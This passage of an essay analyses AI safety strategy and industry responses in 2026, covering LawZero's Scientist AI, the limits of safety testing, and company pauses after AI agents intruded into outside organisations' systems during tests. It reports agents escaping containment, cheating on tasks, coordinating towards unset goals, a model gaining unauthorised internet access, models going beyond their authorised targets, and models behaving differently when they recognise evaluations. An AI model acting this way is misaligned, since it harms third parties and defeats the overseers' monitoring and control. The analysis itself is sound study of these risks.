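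Bengio and colleagues prove a bound of this kind under stated assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous Predictors are. The bound does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute. It is also relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data, so it does not rule out dangers that the data don't reveal. A company could still use a safe Predictor as part of an unsafe agent.

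Little of this exists yet. The paper lists what the first stage's conversion program must do but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. In late November 2026, LawZero's website listed research papers but no Scientist AI model. One of the papers tests whether other developers' open-weight models, from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, can detect interference with their internal activity. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models.

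LawZero's resources are growing. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of Nvidia computing time to train and evaluate core components. In September the Canadian and German governments gave it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were together on course to spend about 2 billion US dollars a day on buildings and equipment in 2026, so the grant equals less than four hours of their spending. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, summarises the critics' view that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the best models are so expensive to match and advance so quickly.

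The planned guardrail is a good answer to the worry about lock-in. It wouldn't have to displace language models, and their popularity would give LawZero more potential customers. AI developers can also change methods quickly, as computer vision researchers did after AlexNet. But a guardrail leaves the underlying agent with whatever goals its training gave it. Replacing the agent would require a Scientist AI that performed about as well for a similar price.

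Safer designs probably need their own demonstrations, and safety is harder to demonstrate than capability because a single trial can prove that a system can do something but not that it will never do harm. If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that a system causes serious harm less than once in 10,000 uses would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even those results would be misleading if the system behaved differently under test, which some current models can do because they recognise evaluations.

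Customers and employees can also reward a safer product before anyone has proved it safe. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but thinks Anthropic also pushes others to race by racing itself. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them is worth speeding up the race.

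### Do demonstrations of danger change direction too?

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had joined an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had set.

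These were real events with named victims, so they were much harder to dismiss than a theoretical argument. If failures redirect research as successes do, these events should have changed what the companies built. Both companies did hold back some work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describe the pauses in August, and Reuters reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

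| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning for models nearing release | two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | its largest planned training run | until 28 August |
| Anthropic | some higher-risk training | several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | shelved in September |
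| Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January 2027 |

Another incident caused the 11-day pause. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had agents try to escape from its research environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. A separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

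OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. Less than two months later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for difficult professional work. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra therefore delayed a product but did not end the line of development.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company also built an evaluation, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in a different test, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters turned off. An early version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared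 with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Together the two results suggest that OpenAI had reduced the behaviour it tested for more than the general tendency behind it.

Amodei's response went further than changes to testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to admit evaluators too. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The company was also trying out a 14-day ban on using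 any newly trained model that advances the state of the art to help with research on more capable models.

Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, which officials could extend. This would slow the compounding of the lead described above, because it would limit how quickly each model could help build the next. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours and instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

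The US government refused to slow AI development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that President Trump answered the September appeals by saying that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and that his allies consider the warnings exaggerated or self-serving. Congress was divided and did not act. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. At the end of November Amodei was still asking for a binding federal law.

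It is unclear how much of the companies' restraint the incidents caused. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay in pretraining, but he said this eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, which gave him a reason to say it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. In October, Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, which makes a delay more likely because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic nevertheless released two new models on 9 November.

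Competitors seem to have reacted less. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that mostly reposts other commentary, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, Google kept to a rapid schedule while Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about slowing down.

Investors did not withdraw either. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed its shares in November, the most ever raised in a public offering. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's second essay, though index funds had to buy them that day. Amodei called for slower progress in the essay, but he also showed investors what Claude could do by writing that it had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell as a result.

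The drug failures in Krieger's study gave companies with similar drugs a reason to stop. Demonstrations of AI danger work differently, partly because they also show developers how capable AI is. When an AI agent breaks into a well-defended company, the break-in can persuade one executive to tighten security and another to spend more on AI.

Six months is also a short time in which to judge. Regulation changed the course of nuclear power over many years, and the 2026 intrusions did far less visible harm than a reactor accident might. By December 2026, the intrusions had changed the speed and methods of companies' work by leading them to delay some of it by days or weeks, move staff and add tests. No leading developer had announced that it was giving up agents or would stop competing to build more capable AI.
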